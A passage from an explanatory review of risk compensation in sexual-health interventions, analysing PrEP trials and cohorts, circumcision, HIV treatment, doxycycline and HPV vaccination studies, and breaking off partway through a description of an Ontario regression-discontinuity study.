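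IPERGAY began as a placebo trial of 400 men in France and Canada, who took pills only around the time they had sex. They took two pills between 2 and 24 hours beforehand, one 24 hours later and another 24 hours after that. Men given PrEP had 86 per cent fewer HIV infections than men given the placebo. The researchers, led by Jean-Michel Molina, then offered the drug openly. O Murchu and colleagues report that this open-label phase confirmed that PrEP was highly effective. Condomless receptive sex became somewhat more common during it, although bacterial infections did not rise significantly. The increase in condomless sex is some evidence that the men changed their behaviour once they knew they were protected, but there was no untreated group for comparison, so a wider trend away from condoms could also explain it.

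### PROUD: PrEP now or in a year

In the PROUD trial, which had no placebo, McCormack and colleagues randomly assigned 544 men at 13 sexual health clinics in England to start PrEP either immediately or a year later. Each man knew which group he was in, and earlier trials had already shown that the drug worked. The difference in HIV infections between the groups therefore reflects the combined effect of the drug itself, how regularly the men took it, and how their behaviour changed.

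| Outcome | PrEP at once | PrEP after a year |
|---|---|---|
| New HIV infections | 3 | 20 |
| HIV infections per 100 men a year | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| Men with any bacterial sexually transmitted infection | 57% | 50% |
| Men with rectal gonorrhoea or chlamydia | 36% | 32% |
| Average number of screens for these infections | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Men reporting condomless receptive sex with ten or more partners | 21% | 12% |

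The HIV result was so clear that the trial's steering committee ended the waiting period early. None of the three infections in the immediate group is evidence that PrEP failed in someone taking it. One man had probably caught HIV before he started, another had collected no pills since his first visit, and the third had last collected pills about nine months before he fell ill.

The bacterial infections are a good example of detection bias, although they at first look like risk compensation. Men on PrEP had about 17 per cent more screens because they came to the clinic more regularly to collect their prescriptions. After McCormack and colleagues adjusted for this, the odds of having any of these infections were only 7 per cent higher in the PrEP group, with a range from 22 per cent lower to 46 per cent higher. The odds of rectal gonorrhoea and chlamydia, the best indicators of condomless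 receptive sex, were the same in both groups.

These results are evidence against a large increase in infections, but they do not rule out a moderate one. At the top of the range, about 59 per cent of men on PrEP would have had an infection, compared with 50 per cent of those waiting for it. Adjusting for screening could also hide a small real effect. If some men had extra screens because they had symptoms or an infected partner, riskier sex caused part of the difference in screening.

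The men's own reports give more support to risk compensation. After a year, the groups did not differ significantly in their total number of partners, but more of the men on PrEP reported condomless receptive sex with ten or more partners. That suggests some men used condoms less with partners they would have had anyway. The size of the change is uncertain, because a quarter of the participants did not return the questionnaire and the groups could be compared at only this one point in time.

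Kremer's reasoning about fatalism may explain why this did not lead to a measurable rise in rectal infections. A man who already has many condomless partners is so likely to catch gonorrhoea that a few more add little risk. Frequent screening may also have helped, by finding and treating infections before men passed them on. Or the trial may have been too small to detect a difference.

The precaution that declined most was post-exposure prophylaxis, an emergency course of HIV drugs taken soon after a possible exposure. Doctors prescribed 174 courses to men waiting for PrEP and 14 to men in the immediate group, although both groups had used it about equally in the year before the trial. This counts as risk compensation under the wider definition that health researchers use, but it did little harm because PrEP had made most of the emergency courses unnecessary. The waiting group's use of these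 courses also meant that the trial compared PrEP with a fairly well-protected group.

### How much extra exposure would have cancelled the benefit

In PROUD, the PrEP group caught HIV at 14 per cent of the deferred group's rate, a reduction of 86 per cent. The PrEP group would have needed about seven times (1/0.14) as much exposure as it had to catch HIV as often as the deferred group. The margin of error on the reduction runs from 64 to 96 per cent, so the multiple could be anywhere from 2.8 to 25.

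This is in addition to any compensation that had already taken place, because the 86 per cent reduction comes from men who knew they were on PrEP. Suppose they had doubled their exposure to HIV because they knew. With unchanged behaviour, the drug would then have left 7 per cent of the risk instead of 14, a reduction of 93 per cent. Even doubling their exposure would therefore have offset only (93 − 86)/93, or about 8 per cent, of the drug's benefit.

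A comparison with IPERGAY, a blinded trial with similar men, also suggests that risk compensation did not cancel much of PrEP's protection. PrEP reduced infections by 86 per cent in both trials, and the reduction should have been smaller in PROUD if men had taken many more risks because they knew they were protected. This is only rough evidence, because each trial had few infections and the dosing schedules differed. People may also take pills more reliably when they know the pills are real, which would help to hide the effect of any extra risk-taking.

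McCormack and colleagues say their findings refute the concern that PrEP would be less effective in the real world. That seems fair for HIV infections among men like those in the trial, but the evidence on infections that PrEP does not prevent is weaker.

### The trials taken together

O Murchu and colleagues reviewed trials with a total of 25,051 participants and found no difference between the groups within each trial in condom use or number of partners. Over time, condom use stayed the same in four trials and rose in another four. The number of partners stayed the same in six, fell slightly in four and rose in one, where the researchers thought participants might have under-reported their partners at the start. No trial reported that sexually transmitted infections increased or differed between groups.

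The trials measured behaviour in such different ways that O Murchu and colleagues could not combine the results into one estimate. They graded the certainty of the evidence on effectiveness and safety, but not on risk compensation. A reader could easily assume that the finding on risk compensation shares the high rating they gave to the evidence that PrEP prevents HIV in men who have sex with men.

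The number of trials also makes that finding look stronger than it is. Only PROUD, with 544 participants (about 2 per cent of the total), compared people who knew they were on PrEP with people who knew they were not. In nearly all the other comparisons, both groups had the same beliefs about their pills, so their behaviour should not differ even if people do compensate for PrEP.

Another problem is that many participants did not take their pills. In two large trials in African women, blood tests found the drug in only 24 and 29 per cent of those assigned to PrEP. *PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* explains that people will compensate only if they notice the measure, feel protected by it, want to take more risk and are able to. The study found no increase in unprotected sex, and it checked women's reports by testing for traces of semen. But at some visits fewer than half of the women said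 they had taken all their pills in the previous week, and a woman who knows she has missed pills has little reason to feel protected.

### Male circumcision

Circumcision avoids several of these problems. There is no placebo for it, so every man knows which group he is in, and its effect doesn't depend on his remembering to take doses. Researchers in South Africa, Uganda and Kenya randomly assigned men to be circumcised either immediately or later, to see whether circumcision reduced HIV infection.

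According to Marcus and colleagues, the trials' results on sexual behaviour differed. In South Africa, circumcised men had more partners and more sexual contacts than men in the control group, although both groups reported less risky behaviour than when they joined. In Kisumu, Kenya, and Rakai, Uganda, the two groups behaved about the same.

Because the South African men knew they were circumcised, the 60 per cent fall in their infections already includes the effect of their having 18 per cent more contacts. If the risk of infection rises in proportion to contacts, circumcision would have left 34 per cent of the risk (0.40/1.18) had the groups behaved alike. It would then have reduced infections by 66 per cent, so the extra contacts would have offset about 9 per cent of the benefit. Exposure would have had to rise by a further factor of 2.5 to cancel the remaining benefit, compared with a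 factor of about seven in PROUD.

The men knew they had been circumcised, but they didn't yet know whether this protected them from HIV, because the trials were still testing that. They may therefore have compensated less than men who are circumcised today on a health worker's advice.

Later follow-up in Rakai addresses part of this objection. For three years, researchers followed men who were still uncircumcised when the trial ended, some of whom then chose the operation. The trial results were known by then, and the researchers found no evidence of risk compensation. But the men chose whether to be circumcised, so other differences between those who had the operation and those who declined it could hide a change in behaviour. They had also spent years in a trial that encouraged safer sex.

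### What trial conditions hide about ordinary use

The entry rules exclude some of the people whose behaviour could change most. PROUD admitted only men who had recently had anal sex without a condom and expected to do so again. Men who always used condoms or avoided anal sex altogether because they feared HIV could not take part, including any who would drop these precautions once they had PrEP. Condom use also has less room to fall where few people use condoms to begin with. In *Oral preexposure prophylaxis use and the risk of bacterial sexually transmitted infections*, a study of African women offered PrEP, 89 per cent had not used a condom the last time they had sex before the study began.

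Surveys give a different impression from the trials. *Challenges and opportunities for oral pre-exposure prophylaxis in the prevention of HIV* cites French research in which up to 27 per cent of respondents said they might stop using condoms if PrEP became available, and 42 per cent said they might use them less. People often don't do what they say they might. But these respondents were imagining a drug they knew was real, without a trial's counselling, so their answers may reflect behaviour in ordinary use better than a placebo trial can.

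The way people use PrEP in practice could also make compensation less harmful than the average figures suggest. In *Uptake of pre exposure prophylaxis sexual practices and HIV incidence* (2024), people who reported condomless receptive sex or more partners had higher levels of PrEP in their blood. If people take their pills most reliably when they are taking the most risk, the extra exposure falls mainly on those best protected against HIV, though they would still be exposed to syphilis and gonorrhoea. McCormack and colleagues had hoped to study whether men in PROUD matched their pill-taking to their risk, but too few filled in their diaries.

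Trials also end before habits have had much time to spread. Some of the French respondents feared that PrEP would lead their partners to ask for sex without condoms. When few people take PrEP, a man who wants to stop using condoms still has to persuade partners who don't have its protection. Once many people in a city take it, persuading partners becomes easier, and those who don't take it may find it harder to insist on a condom. Trials that randomise individuals can't reveal this effect, because the men in both groups meet partners from the same community.

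## Condom use and infections where PrEP is in use

Once doctors began prescribing PrEP openly, researchers could study people who knew that the drug was real and that it worked. *Effects of Pre-exposure Prophylaxis for the Prevention of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection* (Traeger, Schroeder and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 17 studies of such people, with 6,671 participants, nearly all of them men who have sex with men. The review left out blinded trials, for the reason given in the last section. One of the 17 studies was the PROUD trial, and the other 16 were observational. Most of the observational studies compared the same people before and after they started PrEP.

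### What changed in the open-label studies

Thirteen of the studies, with 5,008 participants, measured sexual behaviour. None found a significant rise in the share of men who had any sex without a condom. But many of the men already did so some of the time, and this measure can't register a man who goes from sometimes skipping condoms to never using them. Finer measures often did show a change:

- In a Seattle programme, the share of men who never used condoms rose from 10 to 24 per cent within nine months.
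- At a clinic in Rhode Island, men's average number of condomless partners over three months rose from 2.0 to 3.3. Their total number of partners did not rise significantly.
- Among 188 patients of the health provider Kaiser Permanente in San Francisco, 41 per cent used condoms less after six months and 3 per cent used them more. Only 11 per cent had more partners, and 15 per cent had fewer.

So the usual response to PrEP was to stop using condoms but keep about the same number of partners, as some men in PROUD seem to have done. Not everyone responded this way. At a Canadian clinic, 25 per cent of PrEP users reported riskier behaviour after three months and 32 per cent reported safer behaviour.

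Eight studies, with 4,388 participants, had infection results that Traeger and colleagues could pool:

| Infection | Change in odds with PrEP | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Any bacterial infection | +24% | −1% to +54% |
| Any rectal infection | +39% | +3% to +87% |
| Rectal chlamydia | +59% | +19% to +113% |
| Gonorrhoea, any site | +13% | −22% to +64% |
| Syphilis | +12% | −14% to +47% |

The rise in rectal infections fits the reports of less condom use. The ranges should be a little wider, because most studies measured the same people twice and the reviewers could not adjust for this.

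The odds of any infection were 5 per cent higher with PrEP in the four studies that finished before 2016, and 47 per cent higher in the four that finished later. Traeger and colleagues suggest that men had come to trust PrEP more, as one would expect if people adjust slowly. But the difference could be chance, because the ratio of the later estimate to the earlier one is 1.4, with a range from about 0.95 to 2.1, which includes 1 (no difference). Studies with longer follow-up also showed larger increases, and eight studies are too few to separate the effect of a later date from the effect of more time on the drug.

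Comparing PrEP users with other men gives much larger differences. Traeger and colleagues discuss an earlier analysis in which men in PrEP studies were 11 to 45 times as likely to be diagnosed with an infection as men in studies without PrEP. A change in condom use could hardly produce a gap that large. The gap is mostly due to selection, because clinics offer PrEP to men at high risk of HIV.

Counting studies is less precise than pooling their results. *Incidence of sexually transmitted infections in men who have sex with men*, another meta-analysis, lists four cohorts in which sexual behaviour did not change and three in which condom use fell. A study of a few hundred people can easily miss a moderate change, so such a count understates how often behaviour changed.

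### How much of the rise is extra testing

PrEP users usually have tests for other infections every three months, and an invented example shows how much detection bias this can cause. Suppose 100 men catch 100 infections a year, both before and after they start PrEP. Half of the infections cause symptoms, and doctors find all of these. The other half are silent and last six months. Before PrEP, a yearly test finds only the silent infections present that day, about 25, which brings the total to 75 diagnoses a year. On PrEP, tests every three months find all 50 silent infections, so diagnoses rise by a third, to 100, even though the men's behaviour has not changed.

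Testing can also hide a rise in infections, because a man's first test may detect an infection he has had for many months, while each later test detects only those he has caught since the last one. Traeger and colleagues pooled the share of people who tested positive, so their figures could be too high or too low.

PrEPX, a large study in the Australian state of Victoria, had records that allowed a better comparison. It enrolled 4,275 people from 2016 to 2018, and for 1,378 of them the researchers had test results from before they joined. Some had already been taking PrEP. The table shows infections per 100 people a year, and the last column adjusts for how often each person was tested:

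| Group | Year before joining | During the study | Unadjusted change | Adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New to PrEP (837) | 55.1 | 94.2 | +71% | +21% (+6% to +39%) |
| Already using PrEP (541) | 92.4 | 104.1 | +13% | +5% (−8% to +19%) |
| Everyone (1,378) | 69.5 | 98.4 | +41% | +12% (+2% to +23%) |

Among people new to PrEP, the number of tests per year rose from 8.5 to 12.9, which accounts for most of the apparent increase in infections. The remaining increase was mainly in chlamydia, which rose 38 per cent. Gonorrhoea rose 11 per cent and syphilis fell 7 per cent, but neither change was significant.

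The existing users make a rough comparison group, because they had less reason to change their behaviour on joining. If their 5 per cent rise reflects a general trend, starting PrEP raised infections by about 15 per cent, with a range from a 4 per cent fall to a 39 per cent rise, which includes no effect. But a recent rectal infection could qualify a person for PrEPX. As in iPrEx, people who joined after an unusually risky period would probably have had fewer infections afterwards even without PrEP, so the true effect of PrEP may be larger than the table suggests.

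If exposure to HIV also rose by 21 per cent, the increase would offset only about 3 per cent of the protection found in PROUD. The harm from risk compensation appears almost entirely in the infections that PrEP does not prevent.

Danish records give a somewhat higher figure. *Questioning risk compensation* covers 1,326 PrEP users in the capital region of Denmark from 2019 to mid-2022. Infections more than doubled, from 35.3 to 81.2 per 100 people a year, but statistical adjustment reduced the increase to 35 per cent, with a range from 18 to 56 per cent. The number of tests nearly tripled, and the share that came back positive fell slightly, from about 8.9 to 7.8 per cent. That fall does not rule out riskier behaviour, because routine tests of people without symptoms are more often negative. The study period also includes the covid-19 pandemic, which may have changed people's sex lives and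 their visits to clinics.

In *Risk of sexually transmitted infections among U.S. military service members*, 755 men had a 79 per cent lower adjusted risk of any infection while on PrEP than while off it, which seems to contradict the evidence above. But this figure combines estimates that differ by site. Those for gonorrhoea of the throat and rectum were 84 and 23 per cent higher on PrEP, though neither increase was statistically significant. Timing may also explain part of the lower overall risk. If an infection prompts a man to ask for PrEP, infections will cluster in the months before he starts.

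### Who gets the infections

During PrEPX, researchers followed 2,981 people, of whom 25 per cent had 76 per cent of the infections and 52 per cent had none. This distribution alone does not show that a small group caused nearly all of the increase.

Chance alone produces much of this pattern, though. People had about one infection each on average. If everyone had run the same risk, about 26 per cent of people would still have had two or more infections, and they would have had about 63 per cent of the total. The share of people with no infections is more informative. It was 52 per cent, but equal risk would have made it 37 per cent. So risk did differ between people, but less than the headline figure implies.

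Having many partners and taking part in group sex were the best predictors of infection. People with more than 50 anal sex partners in six months had 2.5 times the infection risk of people with one to five. Condom use with casual partners had no significant link with infection once the researchers allowed for other behaviour. One reason could be that gonorrhoea also spreads through oral sex, for which gay men rarely use condoms.

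That result suggests that a fall in condom use need not lead to an equal rise in infections, but it does not mean condoms are useless. People who never used them with casual partners had a 31 per cent higher risk of infection than people who always did, though the estimate ranged from 12 per cent lower to 97 per cent higher. The comparison was imprecise because only 14 per cent of the responses came from consistent users.

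### Men who don't take PrEP

Studies of PrEP users cannot detect a change among everyone else. Gay community surveys in Melbourne and Sydney can, because they question a new sample of men each year, whether or not they take PrEP. Holt, Lea and colleagues (2018), in *Community-level changes in condom use and uptake of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis*, found that PrEP use rose rapidly and that consistent condom use fell just as fast. Most of the change came in a single year, after large public programmes began in 2016. These are the shares among men who had casual partners:

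| Behaviour with casual partners | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Always used condoms | 42% | 31% |
| Sex without condoms, HIV-negative and on PrEP | 5% | 16% |
| Sex without condoms, HIV-negative or untested, not on PrEP | 31% | 29% |

Condom use also fell among men who were not on PrEP. Holt and colleagues found that, among HIV-negative and untested men not taking it, the share who always used condoms fell from 49 to 40 per cent between 2013 and 2017, while the share who had sex without condoms rose from 30 to 39 per cent. They call this community-level risk compensation. These men may think that sex without condoms has become safer in general, or they may have partners who take PrEP.

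Another explanation is that the group of men not on PrEP changed as some of them left it to start PrEP. In 2017, 652 men were on PrEP and having sex without condoms. If all of them had previously been consistent condom users, their departure alone would have cut the share of consistent condom users among the remaining men from 49 to about 38 per cent, close to the observed 40 per cent. That assumption is extreme, however, because the programmes recruited men at high risk of HIV, many of whom were already having sex without condoms. If only half of the 652 had been consistent condom users, the share among the remaining men would have stayed at 49 per cent, and the fall to 40 would reflect a real change in behaviour among men not on PrEP.

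Condom use had also been declining in both cities for more than 15 years, although never as fast as in 2016–17. The researchers said their data on men not using PrEP "suggest but don't prove" an effect, according to Christina Vogt's report on the surveys for the medical news site Consultant360, and that seems right. San Francisco adds some support, because more men there gave up consistent condom use than started PrEP. Between 2011 and 2014, PrEP use rose from zero to 9.6 per cent of HIV-negative men, while consistent condom use fell from 30.5 to 17.5 per cent.

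### How HIV can fall when condom use falls

New HIV diagnoses among men who have sex with men fell by 16 per cent in Victoria and 11 per cent in New South Wales between 2016 and 2017, the largest yearly falls in the period Holt and colleagues studied. In San Francisco, diagnoses fell by 55 per cent between 2012 and 2016.

A calculation shows how both trends can occur together. Take 100 HIV-negative men, of whom 60 always use condoms and 40 never do, and count the risk to a man who uses neither condoms nor PrEP as one unit. Suppose condoms remove 85 per cent of the risk, as in Grant and colleagues' model, and PrEP removes 86 per cent, as in PROUD.

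1. At the start, the total risk is 60 × 0.15 + 40 = 49 units.
2. Then 25 men start PrEP and use no condoms. Fifteen of them used to use condoms and ten did not. The total falls to 45 × 0.15 + 25 × 0.14 + 30 = 40.25 units.
3. Then five more men stop using condoms without starting PrEP, because they feel the danger has passed. The total rises to 44.5 units.

In the second step, condom use falls from 60 to 45 per cent of men, and the risk of HIV falls by 18 per cent. The 15 former condom users have swapped one strong protection for another, so nearly all of the gain comes from the ten men who previously had none. In the third step, five men who are not on PrEP stop using condoms, which cancels about half of that gain, and eleven would cancel all of it. Community-level compensation could therefore do much more harm than anything PrEP users themselves do.

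The calculation leaves out the protection PrEP gives to other people. A man who avoids HIV can't pass it on, so men who don't take PrEP also become safer as more of their partners take it. The calculation also leaves out treatment. Most HIV-positive men in the Australian surveys had so little virus in their blood that tests could not detect it, which makes transmission very unlikely. Testing and treatment were improving during the same years, so PrEP does not account for all of the fall in diagnoses. But those improvements were gradual, and the sharp fall coincided with the arrival of PrEP.

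Later Australian figures show no sign that the gain was short-lived. *Progress towards the UNAIDS 2030 HIV prevention target in New South Wales* reports that PrEP use among men in the state who reported high-risk behaviour rose from 3 per cent in 2015 to 67 per cent in 2020, then held steady to 2022. Among gay and bisexual men across Australia, the share protected by some method during casual sex rose to 75 per cent from 2017 to 2021 while condom use kept falling, according to *Variations in HIV Prevention Coverage*. Younger men, bisexual men and men in suburbs with fewer gay residents were less well protected. These men are the most likely to be harmed if condoms become unusual before PrEP reaches them.

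### The response to HIV treatment

Economists found a much larger behavioural response to effective HIV treatment, which arrived in the mid-1990s, long before PrEP. In *HIV Breakthroughs and Risky Sexual Behavior*, Lakdawalla, Sood and Goldman (2006) estimated that treating people with HIV more than doubled their number of sex partners. They calculated that a change of this size would raise HIV-negative people's risk of infection by at least 44 per cent.

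Like Cohen and Einav, Lakdawalla and colleagues used an instrument, in this case differences between American states in who qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The method fails if states with generous rules also differ in sexual behaviour in ways the researchers did not allow for.

Lakdawalla and colleagues argue that treatment kept people alive and made them healthier, and that healthy people have more sex. This part of the response is closer to the rebound effect than to ordinary risk compensation, because a patient who was too ill to date and then recovers has not necessarily become less cautious. The harm falls on the patients' partners.

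Fear of HIV also seems to have mattered. Risky sex rose sharply among high-risk people in San Francisco after the new drugs appeared in late 1996. The increase was among people who went for HIV tests, while those who did not get tested took fewer risks.

In contrast, research that Traeger and colleagues cite found no increase in risk-taking among gay men who relied on a partner's treatment to prevent transmission, and the pooled analysis that Rojas Castro and colleagues cite found fewer sexually transmitted infections among treated people. The studies cover different people in different periods. A patient recovering from severe illness in the 1990s had much more sexual activity to resume than someone who starts treatment today while still healthy.

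Treatment has also become much better at preventing transmission, so a doubling of partners would now matter less. If treatment halves a person's infectiousness, having twice as many partners cancels the whole benefit to others. If it removes 95 per cent, having twice as many partners raises the remaining risk from 5 to 10 per cent of the original. Behaviour that could have spread HIV in the 1990s would therefore have little effect on it now, provided that people keep taking their medicine.

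### Injections and doxycycline

Nearly all of the evidence on PrEP users comes from people who took pills, usually every day. Newer forms of PrEP are injections that last for months. American regulators approved one of them, lenacapavir, in June 2025, and people need it only twice a year. With injections, users no longer risk feeling protected when they have forgotten their pills. If injections also protect better than pills do, risk compensation should matter even less for HIV.

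Other infections could become more or less common. A man who visits a clinic twice a year instead of four times may have fewer tests, which would give an infection without symptoms longer to spread. Diagnoses could fall while infections rose, the reverse of the detection bias in the PrEP cohorts. Clinics can avoid this by testing as often as before.

Doxycycline is an antibiotic that people can take within three days after sex to prevent bacterial infections, which PrEP does not prevent. In trials among men who have sex with men, it prevented most cases of chlamydia and syphilis but was less reliable against gonorrhoea. If doxycycline removes 70 per cent of the risk of chlamydia, and starting PrEP raises that risk by 38 per cent, as in PrEPX, a man who uses both has 0.30 × 1.38, or 41 per cent, of his original risk.

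Men might respond to doxycycline by using condoms even less. To cancel a 70 per cent reduction, their exposure would have to more than triple, which is unlikely for men who already rarely use condoms. The more serious worry is that frequent doxycycline use will help bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Resistance would also harm people who never took the drug, and it could develop even if nobody's sexual behaviour changed.

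Use of the antibiotic doxycycline also makes infection rates a poorer guide to behaviour. A fall in chlamydia among PrEP users may now result only from more of them taking the drug, rather than from more condom use or fewer partners.

### Whether less condom use is a harm

Some researchers treat any fall in condom use as a drawback of PrEP, while others consider sex without condoms and without HIV to be part of what PrEP is for. i-Base, a British HIV information organisation, took the second view of the Australian results, joking that men could have their condomless sex and at least remain HIV-negative.

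Men presumably stop using condoms because they prefer sex without them. A full account of PrEP's effects should count that as a benefit, just as Henderson wanted Peltzman to count the time faster drivers save, and weigh it against the extra infections. Phanuphak, a researcher, says in HCPLive's *Introduction of PrEP Coincides With Drop in Condom Use* that condoms may now have to be promoted mainly as protection against these infections. She doubts that even testing every three months will soon reduce gonorrhoea and chlamydia. But she also sees why men might not worry much about them, since most have no symptoms, and men don't face the infertility and pelvic disease that the same infections can cause in women.

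Traeger and colleagues suggest that early diagnosis and treatment could offset the effect of the decline in condom use on infections, because an infection that a clinic finds within weeks has less time to spread. If so, the regular tests that come with PrEP could also benefit people who don't take it.

A man who understands these risks may reasonably accept a moderately higher chance of a curable infection. The added risk is harder to justify when it falls on other people. *Condoms are … like public transit* takes its title from one of 19 HIV-negative gay men interviewed in Vancouver, who compared condoms to public transport, "something you want everyone else to take". Each man would like his partners to be careful with everyone else, but has less reason to be careful himself. This is the problem in Talamàs and Vohra's model, where choices that are sensible for each person can leave all of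 them worse off.

As more people take PrEP, others can also feel less free not to take it. Haire, Murphy and colleagues (2021), in *What does PrEP mean for ‘safe sex’ norms?*, interviewed 31 gay men in Sydney while PrEP use was growing rapidly. Condoms had become less central to what the men meant by safe sex, and there was arguably more stigma in not taking PrEP than in taking it. The men also saw regular testing and encouraging friends to use PrEP as ways of looking after their community, which suggests that they had not become careless.

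The increase in infections among PrEP users, probably between 10 and 35 per cent after adjustment for testing, is a modest harm compared with the HIV that PrEP prevents. PrEP therefore looks worthwhile for most users, as long as it remains available. i-Base points out that the decline in condom use would matter more if PrEP use later dropped, because communities might then need to re-establish the habit of using condoms. If a health service suddenly stopped paying for PrEP, this could take years.

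## HPV vaccination and sexual behaviour in comparisons and natural experiments

Human papillomavirus, or HPV, is a sexually transmitted virus that nearly all sexually active people catch at some point. Most infections clear up by themselves, but some persist and can cause genital warts or cancer, especially of the cervix. The vaccine Gardasil, which 49 countries licensed in 2006, protects against the four types of HPV that together cause about 70 per cent of cervical cancers and 90 per cent of genital warts. Health services often give the vaccine to girls aged 11 to 13, to reach them before they start having sex.

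Some parents worry that a girl who feels protected by the HPV vaccine will start having sex earlier, have more partners or stop using condoms. The vaccine doesn't prevent pregnancy, chlamydia or HIV, so researchers can look for these in medical records as signs of riskier behaviour without the vaccine itself affecting the count.

*Tempest in a teapot* (Kasting, Shapiro and colleagues, 2016) cites surveys in which 16 to 26 per cent of parents said the vaccine might lead their child to take more sexual risks. Only 3 to 6 per cent gave this as a reason for refusing it. Some objections concern the message vaccination sends rather than whether it makes girls feel safe. Several Catholic bishops in Canada said that vaccination at school "sends a message that early sexual intercourse is allowed". Such a message could change behaviour even if no girl thought sex had become less dangerous. Studies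 of vaccinated girls' later behaviour test both worries together.

### Two reviews and what they rest on

Kasting and colleagues reviewed 20 studies and concluded that none had found riskier behaviour or more infections after vaccination. A second review, *Human Papillomavirus Vaccination and Sexual Disinhibition in Females* (2016), covered 21 articles from 12 countries and found either no link or a link with safer behaviour. However, it rated the methods of all but one study as moderate or weak.

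The first review's conclusion depends partly on interpretation. Some of its surveys found that vaccinated women were more likely to have had sex, and a Swedish one found that they were more likely to have had a one-night stand. Kasting and colleagues discount these results because many of the women had started having sex before being vaccinated (62 per cent in the Swedish survey), and women who are already sexually active have more reason to ask for the vaccine. This is reasonable, but the same objection applies to surveys in which vaccinated women appear more careful.

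The total of 521,879 participants also makes the evidence look broader than it is. About 90 per cent of them come from two studies, one of American insurance records and one of schoolgirls in Ontario. A survey of 44,052 Nordic women supplies most of the rest, which leaves about 9,000 people for the other 17 studies. In one of these, three of 200 vaccinated girls in Uganda (1.5 per cent) had had sex, compared with five of 200 unvaccinated girls (2.5 per cent).

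All 20 studies were of girls and women. Brouwer, Delinger and colleagues (2019) later studied college-age men as well as women in Michigan and reported the result in their title, *HPV vaccination has not increased sexual activity or accelerated sexual debut*.

### Why vaccinated girls often look more careful

Some of the differences in favour of vaccinated women are large. In the Nordic survey, women vaccinated through an organised programme before they first had sex had 0.27 times the odds of using no contraception that first time. In a British study, unvaccinated women had 2.3 times the odds of a chlamydia diagnosis. If the vaccine caused these differences, it would be making people much more cautious.

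Selection is a more likely explanation. The British study also found that unvaccinated women were more likely to smoke, a difference that the HPV vaccine has no obvious way of causing. Kasting and colleagues note that healthy habits tend to go together, so families who accept one kind of protection probably encourage others.

Education may also play a part, because a vaccination appointment gives a nurse or doctor a chance to discuss sexual health. In interviews with 30 vaccinated American women, 27 per cent said that having the vaccine had made them more aware of sexually transmitted diseases and more cautious. This is a benefit of vaccination programmes, but it can hide compensation. If the advice makes ten girls in 100 more careful and the feeling of protection makes five less careful, a survey will show only a net increase of five in the number being more careful.

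Selection can also make the vaccine look harmful, because doctors recommend it more strongly to patients they believe are sexually active. The direction of the bias probably depends on who decides. When parents choose for a 12-year-old, the vaccinated group will contain more girls from cautious families, but when a 19-year-old chooses for herself, it may contain more women with several partners.

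The Norwegian paper *An observational study comparing HPV prevalence and type distribution* addressed one part of this problem, the order of events, by counting a girl as vaccinated only if she had received a dose at least a year before she first had sex. It found no significant difference in sexual behaviour between 239 vaccinated girls and 73 others. However, the girls or their parents had chosen the vaccine.

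Researchers in England instead compared girls by whether their school offered the vaccine, regardless of who accepted it. At four schools that offered it, 41.2 per cent of girls aged 16 and 17 had had sex, compared with 41.6 per cent at three schools that did not. Comparing by school removes the effect of each family's choice, though seven schools can easily differ in other ways. The margin of error also includes a rise from 42 to about 50 per cent.

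### Clinic and insurance records

Bednarczyk, Davis and colleagues (2012), in *Sexual Activity–Related Outcomes After Human Papillomavirus Vaccination of 11- to 12-Year-Olds*, used medical records instead of girls' own reports of their sex lives. They followed 1,398 girls in an American health plan for up to three years, of whom 493 had received the HPV vaccine. They counted any test for or diagnosis of pregnancy or a sexually transmitted infection, and any advice about contraception. After adjusting for how often the girls used health care, they found that these events were 29 per cent more common in the vaccinated group, with a confidence interval from 8 per cent less common to 80 per cent more common.

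Bednarczyk and colleagues concluded that vaccination was not associated with increased sexual activity. The result is not statistically significant, but it is poor evidence for that conclusion because the confidence interval includes a very large increase. The measure is also ambiguous. Asking a doctor about contraception is a sign of sexual activity but also of taking care, and a girl who gets tested may be behaving more responsibly than one who needs a test and doesn't get one.

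Jena and colleagues had far more data. In *Incidence of sexually transmitted infections after human papillomavirus vaccination among adolescent females* (2015), they used insurance claims from 2005 to 2010 to compare 21,610 vaccinated American girls aged 12 to 18 with 186,501 unvaccinated girls of the same ages. The table gives the number per 1,000 who had a claim for chlamydia, gonorrhoea, herpes, HIV or syphilis:

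| Group | Year before vaccination | Year after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 4.3 | 6.8 | 56% |
| Unvaccinated, over the same period | 2.8 | 4.2 | 50% |

In the year before vaccination, the infection rate was already about 55 per cent higher among the girls who later had the vaccine than among those who did not. In the year after, it was about 62 per cent higher. Infections rose in both groups between the two years, as one would expect when teenagers get a year older. A study that began after vaccination would have missed the earlier difference and could have reported strong evidence of risk compensation.

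Jena and colleagues therefore compared the two increases, a method called difference-in-differences. The odds of infection rose 5 per cent more in the vaccinated group, with a range from 20 per cent less to 38 per cent more. Fred Hutch's *HPV vaccine* (2015), a news article from the cancer research centre, reported that infections had increased at exactly the same rate in the two groups. That claim is too strong, because an increase of 21 per cent, as seen among new PrEP users in the Australian PrEPX study, is well within the range.

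The two groups had "the same increase" only in percentage terms. In absolute terms, the rate rose by 2.5 per 1,000 among vaccinated girls and by 1.4 per 1,000 among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Percentages are probably the fairer comparison because the groups started at different levels.

The result was similar at ages 15 to 18 and 12 to 14, but the study followed the girls for only a year, so it is most informative about the older ones. It could not have detected an effect of vaccination at 12 on a girl's choices at 16.

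### The Ontario birth-date cut-off

In *Effect of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination on clinical indicators of sexual behaviour*, Smith, Kaufman and colleagues (2014) used a natural experiment, a comparison in which a law, date or age limit decides who gets an intervention. In September 2007, Ontario, Canada, began offering free vaccination to girls in grade 8, who are about 13. A girl born on 1 January 1994 could get all three doses free, but the family of a girl born a day earlier would have had to pay about $400.

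Families could not choose their daughters' birthdays with this in mind, so girls on either side of the date should be alike in everything except their access to the vaccine. The researchers looked for a sudden change in risk at that date, a method called regression discontinuity:

1. They collected health records for 260,493 girls born from 1992 to 1995, about half of them on each side of the cut-off.
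2. They checked that the programme had made a difference. Fewer than 1 per cent of the girls who were too old for it had all three doses by the end of grade 9, compared with 51 per cent of those who were eligible.
3. They counted pregnancies and sexually transmitted infections other than HPV from the start of grade 10 to March of grade 12. There were 15,441 girls with at least one of these, or 5.9 per cent.
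4. They estimated how much the risk changed at the cut-off. This gives the effect of being eligible, whether or not a girl had the vaccine.
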